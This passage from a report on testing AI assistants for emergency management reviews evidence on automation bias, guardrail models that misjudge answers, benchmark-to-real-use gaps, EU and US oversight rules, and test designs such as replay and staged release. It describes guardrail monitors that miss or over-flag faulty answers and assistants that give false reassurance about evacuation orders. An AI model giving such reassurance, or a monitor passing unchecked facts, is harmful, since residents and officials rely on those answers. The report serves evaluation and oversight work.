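GPT-5-nano, by contrast, rejected too many answers. With the English policy, it rejected 29 of the 180 answers, while the human rater rejected seven. At least 22 of its rejections were therefore false alarms by the rater's lenient standard, which allowed up to three violations per answer. Staff who reviewed only the flagged answers would have spent most of their time on acceptable ones.

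The guardrails also judged facts they could not check. In one question, an Iranian in Milan asked how many days they had to appeal against a rejected asylum claim. The models' answers ranged from about 15 to 30 days and were inconsistent between English and Farsi. FlowJudge nevertheless described answers to this question as fully compliant and factual. A guardrail for evacuation advice would make the same kind of mistake if it had no access to the sheriff's current orders.

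The test is small. One person supplied all the human ratings, and FlowJudge and Glider ran only once. Still, its results are a good reason to test a guardrail separately in every language that residents use, which can be a lot of languages. The Ask CAL FIRE chatbot launched with 70.

### When the person is the author of the error

Review assumes that one party drafts and another checks. The Alabama emergency manager who published the inaccurate graphic of Hurricane Isaias seems to have had both jobs. Laura Myers said the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", but he apparently couldn't judge whether the meteorology was right. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the county, so it is unclear whether or how he checked the graphic.

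Banning generative AI may not prevent this. Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use it, but that Myers and most other experts think its use is probably already widespread. A ban could make things worse if staff who secretly use a chatbot are afraid to ask a colleague to check its answers.

In January 2026, a local National Weather Service office, though staffed by experts, made a similar error when it posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map with town names that AI had invented. Mellen (2026) reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the service corrected the map after the media asked about it. According to The Spokesman-Review, the agency doesn't commonly use AI for public material but doesn't prohibit it.

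Anyone with an ordinary map could have found the false names in a minute. The forecasters may have checked the wind forecast, which was their own work, and assumed that the background map was fine. If so, they had the knowledge and time to catch the error but didn't think to look for it. A second person with a short checklist that included place names would probably have caught it.

### Dispatchers and cardiac arrest alerts

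There appears to be no published experiment in which emergency managers check an assistant's answers under time pressure. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest study with emergency staff, a randomised trial in Copenhagen. The system analysed the words in live emergency calls, rather than answering questions from documents, and displayed an alert when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. The software hid the alert for a randomly chosen half of the calls it flagged.

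Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% of 336 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest with or without the alert, although the alert typically appeared about 20 seconds earlier than that. In 22 calls, the dispatcher saw a correct alert and still didn't recognise the arrest.

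The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The result is consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost seven points.

Dispatchers who ignored an alert were not necessarily careless. About 82% of the alerts in the group that saw them were false, so a dispatcher judging a single alert knows it is probably wrong. The researchers calculated that acting on every alert in both groups would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests. It would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls that didn't need one, about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised emergency ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%, which may well be worth it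 for a condition that kills within minutes.

If an agency adds "please check this answer" warnings to an assistant and most of them turn out to be unnecessary, staff will have good reason to skip them, and will skip some of the important ones too.

### Trauma teams that ignored good advice

Trauma care also requires quick decisions with incomplete information. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians had no AI support in some cases, a display summarising the patient's information in others, and in the rest a display that also recommended a decision at the end. The researchers set 75% of the recommendations to be correct.

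The summary with a recommendation improved clinicians' decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Clinicians were right about 56% of the time without support and 64% to 68% of the time with recommendations. The summary alone had no clear effect, but the difference between the two kinds of support could be chance, so this isn't solid evidence that an agency should prefer recommendations to summaries.

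Clinicians also missed or disregarded many correct recommendations. In about a third of the decisions with a correct recommendation, they had answered and moved on before it appeared. When they saw a correct recommendation after choosing a wrong answer, they switched to the right one 15 times and kept their answer 51 times. Twelve of the 35 participants said they ignored the recommendations altogether, some because they didn't know how the developers had trained the system.

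Wrong advice did little damage in this experiment. Clinicians saw an incorrect recommendation in 71 decisions and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two. They had usually made up their minds before they saw the advice, which probably protected them from bad recommendations and limited the benefit of good ones.

Research with other doctors suggests that expertise can have a similar effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a list of possible diagnoses from an AI model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. An assistant's high scores therefore don't guarantee that its users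 will do better.

### Experts who followed bad advice

Other experiments have found much more automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

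If reviewers of the 250 faulty drafts did only as well as the very experienced radiologists, they would miss about 136. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a document assistant, because a reviewer can open the source of a statement, while a radiologist must rely on their own reading of an image. It may be about right for reviewers who don't open the source.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) had pilots choose an airport for an unplanned landing in a simulated emergency. In one scenario, the AI system recommended Hanover, which the airline also preferred, but the pilots needed to consider the traffic there. Six of the eight pilots who received the recommendation chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who worked without AI. With groups this small, the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to enormous. The pilots accepted a plausible plan without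 asking about a fact it left out, and an emergency manager might similarly accept an evacuation route without asking about the traffic on it.

### What a deadline changes

Two experiments compared the same task with and without a time limit. In Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues' *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), 316 members of the public solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the advice before answering, while others had to give their own answer first.

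In *Stuck on Suggestions* by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds.

| Measure | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Swaroop and colleagues* | | |
| Followed wrong or second-best advice, shown first | 41% | 59% |
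| Followed wrong or second-best advice, shown after own answer | 36% | 44% |
| Average score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Average score with advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| *Rosbach and colleagues* | | |
| Correct judgement overturned by wrong AI estimate | 7% | 7% |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average error in all cases without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error in all cases with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

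Time pressure made members of the public considerably more likely to follow bad advice if they saw it before answering. Among those who answered first, the rate rose from 36% to 44%, an increase that could be due to chance. But the AI also helped more under time pressure, raising the average score by 23 points with a time limit and 11 points without one. People in a hurry made many mistakes of their own, and because the advice was usually good, it prevented more mistakes than it caused.

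An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues with 159 people found no clear increase in reliance on bad advice under time pressure. Each participant worked both with and without a timer. People kept working quickly after the timer was removed, which may have hidden the effect. If emergency staff do the same, their checks in a quiet hour could be as hasty as those in the busy hour before it.

#### How much weight experts gave the AI

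Researchers often measure reliance with the weight of advice:

$$\text{Weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 40%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model, in which the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without a time limit to 0.48 with one, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

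*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), from the same line of research, reports that pathologists without a deadline followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own. Time pressure weakened this pattern, which suggests that they became less likely to treat a large disagreement as a reason for doubt, even though a second look would be most useful in those cases.

The 7% figure means that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of all 560 assessments. The 560 include the many in which the AI was right, so the share among assessments with wrong advice must be higher. However, a judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25% threshold, and people's estimates near that threshold might have crossed it after two weeks even without AI. The AI also corrected 29 wrong judgements. By this count it did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced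 the average error.

#### Should people answer first?

The experiments suggest that people resist bad advice better if they have already formed their own view, but forming one takes time. In the puzzle experiment, participants under a time limit took 55 seconds per question when they answered before seeing the advice and 41 seconds when they saw the advice first. Their scores were nearly the same, at 76% and 74% respectively. The extra 14 seconds is easy to justify for a decision about whether to evacuate a hospital, but would be harder to justify for each of several hundred routine questions.

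The method also works only if the official can form a view, and someone who asks an assistant how many beds a shelter has usually doesn't know the answer. The software could instead display the source passage above the generated answer, so that the official reads the evidence first. This adaptation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

The studies also looked at people working alone on separate cases. In an operations centre, ten officials may use the same assistant during the same flood. If it gives all of them the same wrong route, their agreement could look like confirmation that the route is right.

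### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters in practice, since some of the trauma clinicians worried that ignoring an AI recommendation could cause distrust in their team or have legal consequences.

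The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and to triage emergency patients. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alert would probably be in the first group if an agency introduced it now. An assistant that only finds rules in an emergency plan probably isn't on the list, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. If an agency started using the same assistant to rank calls for help, the system could become high-risk, and the agency could take on a developer's legal duties.

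An assistant that summarises calls for a dispatcher is a harder case. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk, but the developer must document why the exemption applies. A summary that leaves out "he isn't breathing" could easily change which ambulance goes first, so an agency shouldn't assume summarising is harmless.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An agency buying a dispatch system should confirm which date applies to its contract, but it has good reason to prepare either way.

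The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place.

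Under this definition, a federal assistant that decided who received disaster aid would probably be high-impact, but one that helped staff search a manual probably wouldn't be unless staff based safety decisions mainly on its answers. The memorandum doesn't bind counties and cities, whose officials make most evacuation decisions. It wouldn't have covered the Alabama emergency manager's graphic even if he had used an approved tool.

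Neither the Act nor the memorandum sets a minimum share of faulty answers that reviewers must catch. An agency could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to reject answers and still not know whether that person catches 60% or 90% of the faulty ones.

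## Do higher benchmark scores mean safer use in operations?

Nobody knows how many faulty answers a reviewer will catch, so an agency has good reason to want an assistant that produces fewer of them. Choosing an assistant for its higher benchmark score makes people safer only if five conditions hold, and researchers have tested some of these conditions much more than others.

| Condition | How it can fail during a wildfire | Evidence on disaster assistants |
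|---|---|---|
| The test questions resemble real ones | Residents leave out their address or use a local name for a road | Ask CAL FIRE's answers changed when journalists reworded a question |
| The data are current | The sheriff issued a new order ten minutes ago | The weather-alert replay tests this, but benchmarks with fixed documents can't |
| The score measures what matters | A fluent, detailed answer recommends a closed road | Grounding and coverage scores each measure part of it |
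| The user acts on the answer | The resident waits for a neighbour to confirm it | A little, on trust and intentions |
| The action helps | The resident leaves but gets stuck in traffic | None from the tests of disaster assistants |

The evidence on whether users act is indirect. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and were more inclined to protect themselves when the two agreed. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. They may not do the same in real emergencies, because saying in an experiment that you would leave home is much easier than leaving. If they do, an official order could protect some people from an assistant's false reassurance, provided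 they see the order.

People can also like advice without acting on it. In the experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred ChatGPT's advice to another person's, but neither changed their decisions. Donating is very different from evacuating, but the result is a good reason not to treat a satisfaction survey as evidence that residents will follow an assistant's advice.

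### How a 95% score became 34%

The clearest evidence of how far performance can fall between a test and real use comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. Participants listed the conditions they might have and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

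| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group named conditions better than the people who had access to a model, and chose what to do about equally well. Access to the model therefore didn't help, even though the model scored almost perfectly on its own.

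*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial's data to estimate where performance fell. The models scored 95% with complete descriptions written by doctors, 83% with single messages written by patients, and 64% in a back-and-forth conversation. People's final answers scored 34%. A benchmark with realistic messages and conversations could have detected the first 31 points of the drop. The other 30 points depended on what people did with the models' answers, so only a study with people could have detected them.

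Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In the most extreme case, two people gave the model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between the neat cases in benchmarks and what people first tell a model. The same gap exists when a resident asks "Do I have to leave my house?" without giving an address. The drop could be smaller for evacuation questions, because checking one address against a list of orders is simpler than choosing among many illnesses. The models in the trial are also old, and newer ones may generate better questions.

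Higher benchmark scores don't necessarily mean safer use, even when the users are professionals. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which health workers changed their plans for testing patients after seeing a model's advice. The notes they wrote with its help got better ratings, but the workers became no better at testing the patients who needed it.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study from 16 clinics in Kenya in which a model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases but included harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Unless the two figures cover different encounters, most of the harmful recommendations must have come in cases counted as matching the guidelines. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice 59% of the time, or in about 4.6% of all encounters. A follow-up review found that no patient was harmed as a result, so a count of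 harmful recommendations can overstate the actual harm as well as understate it.

### What benchmarks are good for

Raman and colleagues consider benchmarks necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. A low score is often more informative than a high one, because a model that fails when it has the right passage will probably also fail without it. Benchmarks also help developers locate a fault. For example, DisastQA's separate scores for perfect and noisy evidence show how much irrelevant passages reduce a model's performance.

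Benchmarks are also cheap to repeat. The main weather-alert test took 585 model calls and cost Fadurudeen $4.73. An agency could afford to rerun such a test after every update to check whether anything had become worse.

It is less certain whether benchmarks can identify the best assistant for the public. Bean and colleagues also gave the models exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Results from simulated conversations, in which a language model played the patient, were only weakly related to the results with real people. But the comparison covers only three models, each on ten scenarios. It is good evidence that a model's knowledge of a topic doesn't predict how well people will use the model on that topic, but weak evidence about whether benchmark scores can be used to distinguish good models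 from poor ones.

Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a "BenchmarkCard", a short form stating its assumptions. The card records who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the test involves a conversation, who makes the final decision and what the score measures. DisastQA's card would record that a language model drafted the questions and researchers revised them, that the model being tested gets a single message, and that nobody acts on the answer. An official could see from the card that DisastQA is a better guide to how a model would perform in desk research than in a public evacuation service.

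### What a clean test can prove

A test without any failures may seem to prove that an assistant is safe, but a small one proves very little. If the assistant fails in a share $p$ of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test is the one that would produce such a result 5% of the time:

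$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Cases without a failure | The failure rate may still be about |
|---|---|
| 16 | 19% |
| 69 | 4.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fadurudeen's intervals are slightly wider because he used a more cautious formula. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an agency needs about 3,000 cases with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about 20 failures if residents asked 20,000 questions during a large fire.

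The cases also have to be independent. If 3,000 test questions all concern the same evacuation order, they mostly test whether the assistant can handle that order. Fadurudeen's 69 alert cases came from only 59 separate weather events. The rule applies only to situations like the ones in the test, so 3,000 error-free answers about coastal flooding would not show that an assistant is safe during a tornado.

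Small tests are much better at detecting large differences than at confirming low risk. Fadurudeen's 69 cases were enough to show that access to alerts helped, but too few to show that the remaining risk is tiny.

### When the scoring misses the failures

In Fadurudeen's 16-case pilot, the version that had no alerts but was instructed to say so never gave false reassurance, which "looked like a complete fix". In the full test, it gave false reassurance in 31 of 69 cases (44.9%). Fadurudeen concludes that the pilot was too small.

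Sample size can't be the whole explanation, however. If the true rate had been 44.9%, the chance of 16 clean cases in a row would have been about 1 in 14,000. The pilot must have differed from the full test in its cases or its scoring, and Fadurudeen changed both during the project.

The scoring may well have been responsible. His automatic check searched for certain text patterns and found only 4 of the 57 cases of false reassurance that he found by reading the answers. It also wrongly flagged 17 other answers. Text matching can find a phrase such as "no active alerts", but it can easily miss "it looks like a quiet evening", and all 57 answers were of this indirect kind. The check flagged only 4 of the 69 answers from the version with the disclosure instruction. If he scored the pilot in a similar way, the chance of seeing no flags in 16 cases would have been about 38%.

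The automatic check also wrongly showed that the disclosure instruction cut false reassurance, from 21.7% to 5.8%. A hand count showed no reduction. A developer who trusted the check would have released a fix that didn't work.

If a check catches only a share $r$ of the failures, a test in which it flags nothing still allows a failure rate of about

$$p\approx\frac{3}{r\,n}$$

If a check catches 7% of failures and flags none of 3,000 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. An agency would need about 43,000 cases without a flag to get that figure below 1 in 1,000. It is therefore important for people to read a sample of the answers the software did not flag. Reading all 3,000 at one a minute would take 50 hours, while generating them at Fadurudeen's prices would cost about $24, so reading would be the main expense.

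The format of a test can also change the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) investigated reports that AI models underestimate how urgently patients need care. Researchers sent models realistic patient messages, let them reply in free text instead of picking from a list, and sorted the replies by urgency. They attribute part of the reported failure rate to the format of the original test. An agency whose users will type freely should therefore test the assistant's free-text answers.

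### Tests closer to real operations

Several kinds of test can check conditions that a benchmark leaves out. None covers everything, and the more realistic ones usually cost more per case.

| Test | Can show | Can't show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of real events | Whether answers match the alerts in force at the time | What users would do | Recording events live and reading the answers |
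| Repeated and reworded questions | Whether the answer depends on luck or phrasing | Whether a consistent answer is correct | Extra model calls |
| Tabletop exercise | Whether officials notice planted errors | How the system copes with real demand | Several hours of staff time |
| Full exercise | Whether the assistant works alongside radios, maps and other agencies | How often rare failures occur | Months of planning and many staff |
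| Running beside staff | Errors on real questions with live data | How staff would react to the answers | Connecting the systems and comparing decisions |
| Staged release | How people really use the assistant | Rare failures, at least early on | Monitoring, and some risk to users |
| Incident reporting | Failures that nobody thought to test for | The failure rate | Staff to investigate |

#### Asking the same question again

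In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with a method from factory quality control. Engineers check a gauge by having several people measure the same parts several times, which shows how much of the variation comes from the gauge and how much from the people. Here, GPT-4 was the gauge, 391 simulated patients were the parts, and nine prompts from disaster physicians took the place of the people.

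GPT-4 sorted each patient into one of the four colours of START, a standard triage protocol. Red means the patient needs immediate treatment, yellow means treatment can wait, green means the patient can walk, and black means the patient is dead or unlikely to survive. The researchers ran every combination of patient and prompt ten times and collected 35,190 decisions.

The model chose the same colour all ten times in only 49.3% of the combinations, and 27 of the 391 patients got the same colour in every repeat with every prompt. This inconsistency shows that some answers were wrong even without an answer key, because two different colours for the same patient can't both be right. Measured against the experts' key, accuracy averaged 63.9% and ranged from 46.7% to 72.0% depending on the prompt.

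The most dangerous mistake, giving red patients too low a priority, was also hard to see in the averages. GPT-4 gave patients too low a priority in only 3.1% of all decisions, compared with 10% in an earlier analysis of human triage, but the rate for red patients was 19.1%. Only 35 patients were red, so these mistakes barely changed the overall rate.

The study dates from September 2023 and used a general model without retrieval, so its error rates are out of date, but its method is still useful. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models change their triage recommendations when the patient's wording varies in medically irrelevant ways.

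A single try can easily miss such errors. If an assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, testers need 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. But repeats of one question don't count as independent cases under the 3/n rule.

#### Exercises

An agency could use exercises to estimate how often its own officials catch an assistant's errors. Organisers could plant faults in the assistant's answers, such as an outdated shelter list, and count how many the officials notice. They could do this in a tabletop exercise, where officials talk through a scenario, or in a full exercise, where they also move people and equipment.

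In the Pacific Northwest laboratory's 2025 "technology exercises", participants designed imaginary tools rather than using a working assistant. Betzsold and colleagues had them assemble the tools from cards that listed capabilities, displays and methods of control, then discuss in groups how each tool might help or go wrong. The researchers chose cards they considered technically feasible within five to ten years, and left cost, law and politics out of the assessment.

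The participants' fears would make good test scenarios, though. For a tool that gives agencies a shared picture of an incident, participants expected some of the data to be conflicting, false or missing. For a tool that drafts public alerts, they worried that staff would send drafts without checking them and that criminals would use the system to send false alerts. No published exercise appears to have tested a working retrieval-augmented assistant on scenarios like these in an operations centre. Emergency management specialists interviewed by PNNL, the same laboratory, repeatedly asked for better testing, particularly in real emergencies, and the laboratory has also recommended a dedicated testbed.

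#### Running beside staff

An agency can also run an assistant on real questions and live data, saving its answers for later review instead of showing them to staff. Reviewers then compare the answers with what staff decided and with what turned out to be true. When the assistant and staff disagree, staff may have been wrong, so reviewers need a record of what staff knew at the time.

This method tests the assistant on real wording and current data without putting anyone at risk. The agency could later measure the effect on staff's decisions by showing them a random half of the answers, as in the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts.

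The main drawback is that most days are quiet. A county that receives 200 questions a day would collect 3,000 in about two weeks, possibly without an evacuation in that time. Replay can supply the missing rare events.

#### Staged release and incident reports

In a staged release, an agency might open the assistant first to its own staff, then to a small group of residents, and then to everyone, if it meets agreed criteria at each stage. Raman and colleagues recommend a similar approach in health care, in which developers start with a benchmark, test its assumptions one at a time and measure performance again each time.

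A small release limits the harm but also makes failures less likely to show up. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, 500 answers have only about a 39% chance of including one. Ending a stage after a set number and variety of cases therefore makes more sense than ending it after a set number of weeks.

Ask CAL FIRE shows how much developers can learn from real users. The Markup reports that Issac Sanchez and a team of about four people tested the chatbot before its release with questions they expected from the public. After the release, the agency reviewed the questions people actually asked to find answers that needed fixing. In early May 2025, the chatbot couldn't answer "What can you help me with?", but by mid-June it could. Reviewing real questions is a sensible way to improve a service, but a trial with a small group of users might have caught such a basic problem before the whole state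 had access.

Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that no tester imagined, but not how common they are, because a resident wrongly told that there is no evacuation order may never find out or may be unable to report it. An agency should save each question with its time, the retrieved passages, the live data, the model version and the answer, so that it can replay a reported failure after every update. In the Pacific Northwest laboratory's summary of promising approaches, Barr and colleagues also include auditing and incident response for AI systems.

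### Conditions that tests usually leave out

One group in the 2025 exercises wanted the tool it imagined to work offline. A realistic test would cut the connection before a search, during the search and halfway through an answer. An assistant with a stored copy of the county plan could still explain the shelter's rules on pets, but it should pass only if it shows the plan's date and says that it can't check for current orders.

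A benchmark usually gives the model as much time as it needs, but in an emergency many people may ask questions at once. Suppose 6,000 residents each ask a question within ten minutes, or ten per second, and the service can answer eight per second. After ten minutes, 1,200 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait another two and a half minutes. The alert feed or map service may also start rejecting requests, so a load test should include those systems and check the answers as well as the delays.

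Passing tests in English is weak evidence that an assistant is safe in Farsi, because even the guardrails that check its answers can behave differently in the two languages. Testing 3,000 cases in each of Ask CAL FIRE's 70 languages would require 210,000 cases, which is unrealistic for most agencies. Some faults, such as a broken alert feed, affect every language, so agencies could test for those once. They could then concentrate on the most common languages in their area and on phrases where a mistranslation would be most dangerous, such as "evacuation order" and "evacuation warning".

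When a fire or flood crosses county lines, the counties' emergency plans can contradict each other. One county's plan might send evacuees over a bridge that the neighbouring county has reserved for ambulances. Participants in the 2025 exercises described reconciling information from different authorities as slow and difficult. Most benchmarks have a single correct answer for each question, so they can't properly test how an assistant handles such conflicts. A better test would give an official's assistant credit for presenting both plans and naming the person who can settle the conflict. A resident needs the instruction that currently applies, or a number to call if the assistant can't determine it.

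### Setting the test before choosing the vendor

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies how governments use AI, told The Markup that agencies should decide how a chatbot should perform before they select a vendor, ideally using benchmarks from an independent third party, and assess its benefits and risks before releasing it. Once an agency has paid for a product, it has a strong incentive to accept whatever the product can do.

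For a public evacuation assistant, the criteria might look like this:

- In 300 separate replayed events, no answer denies or plays down an active order. This would rule out a failure rate above about 1% for similar events.
- Ten ways of asking the same question produce the same instruction.
- Every answer about a current hazard gives the time of the data.
- When the alert feed fails, the assistant always tells the user that it couldn't check.
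- The vendor reruns the tests after each update, and the agency keeps some of the cases secret so that nobody can tune the product to them.

These thresholds are illustrative, and an agency with many users would need a stricter first criterion. A county with one emergency manager can hardly do all of this alone. States or national bodies could test the common parts of a product once and publish the results, leaving counties to check their own plans, zones and feeds. AIDE, an initiative of the Markle Foundation, Aspen Digital and RAND, could do this shared work. According to StateScoop's *Aspen Digital initiative aims to bring practical AI tools to emergency management*, it is developing best practices for state and local governments.

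Mila Gascó-Hernandez, the University at Albany researcher, adds that agencies should involve the public before launch. They should work out which questions people are likely to ask, check that these represent the whole population they serve, and have residents try the system. A test with a few dozen residents can quickly reveal problems with ordinary wording, though it can't prove that dangerous answers are rare. For example, a resident testing Ask CAL FIRE would probably have asked what to put in a "go bag".
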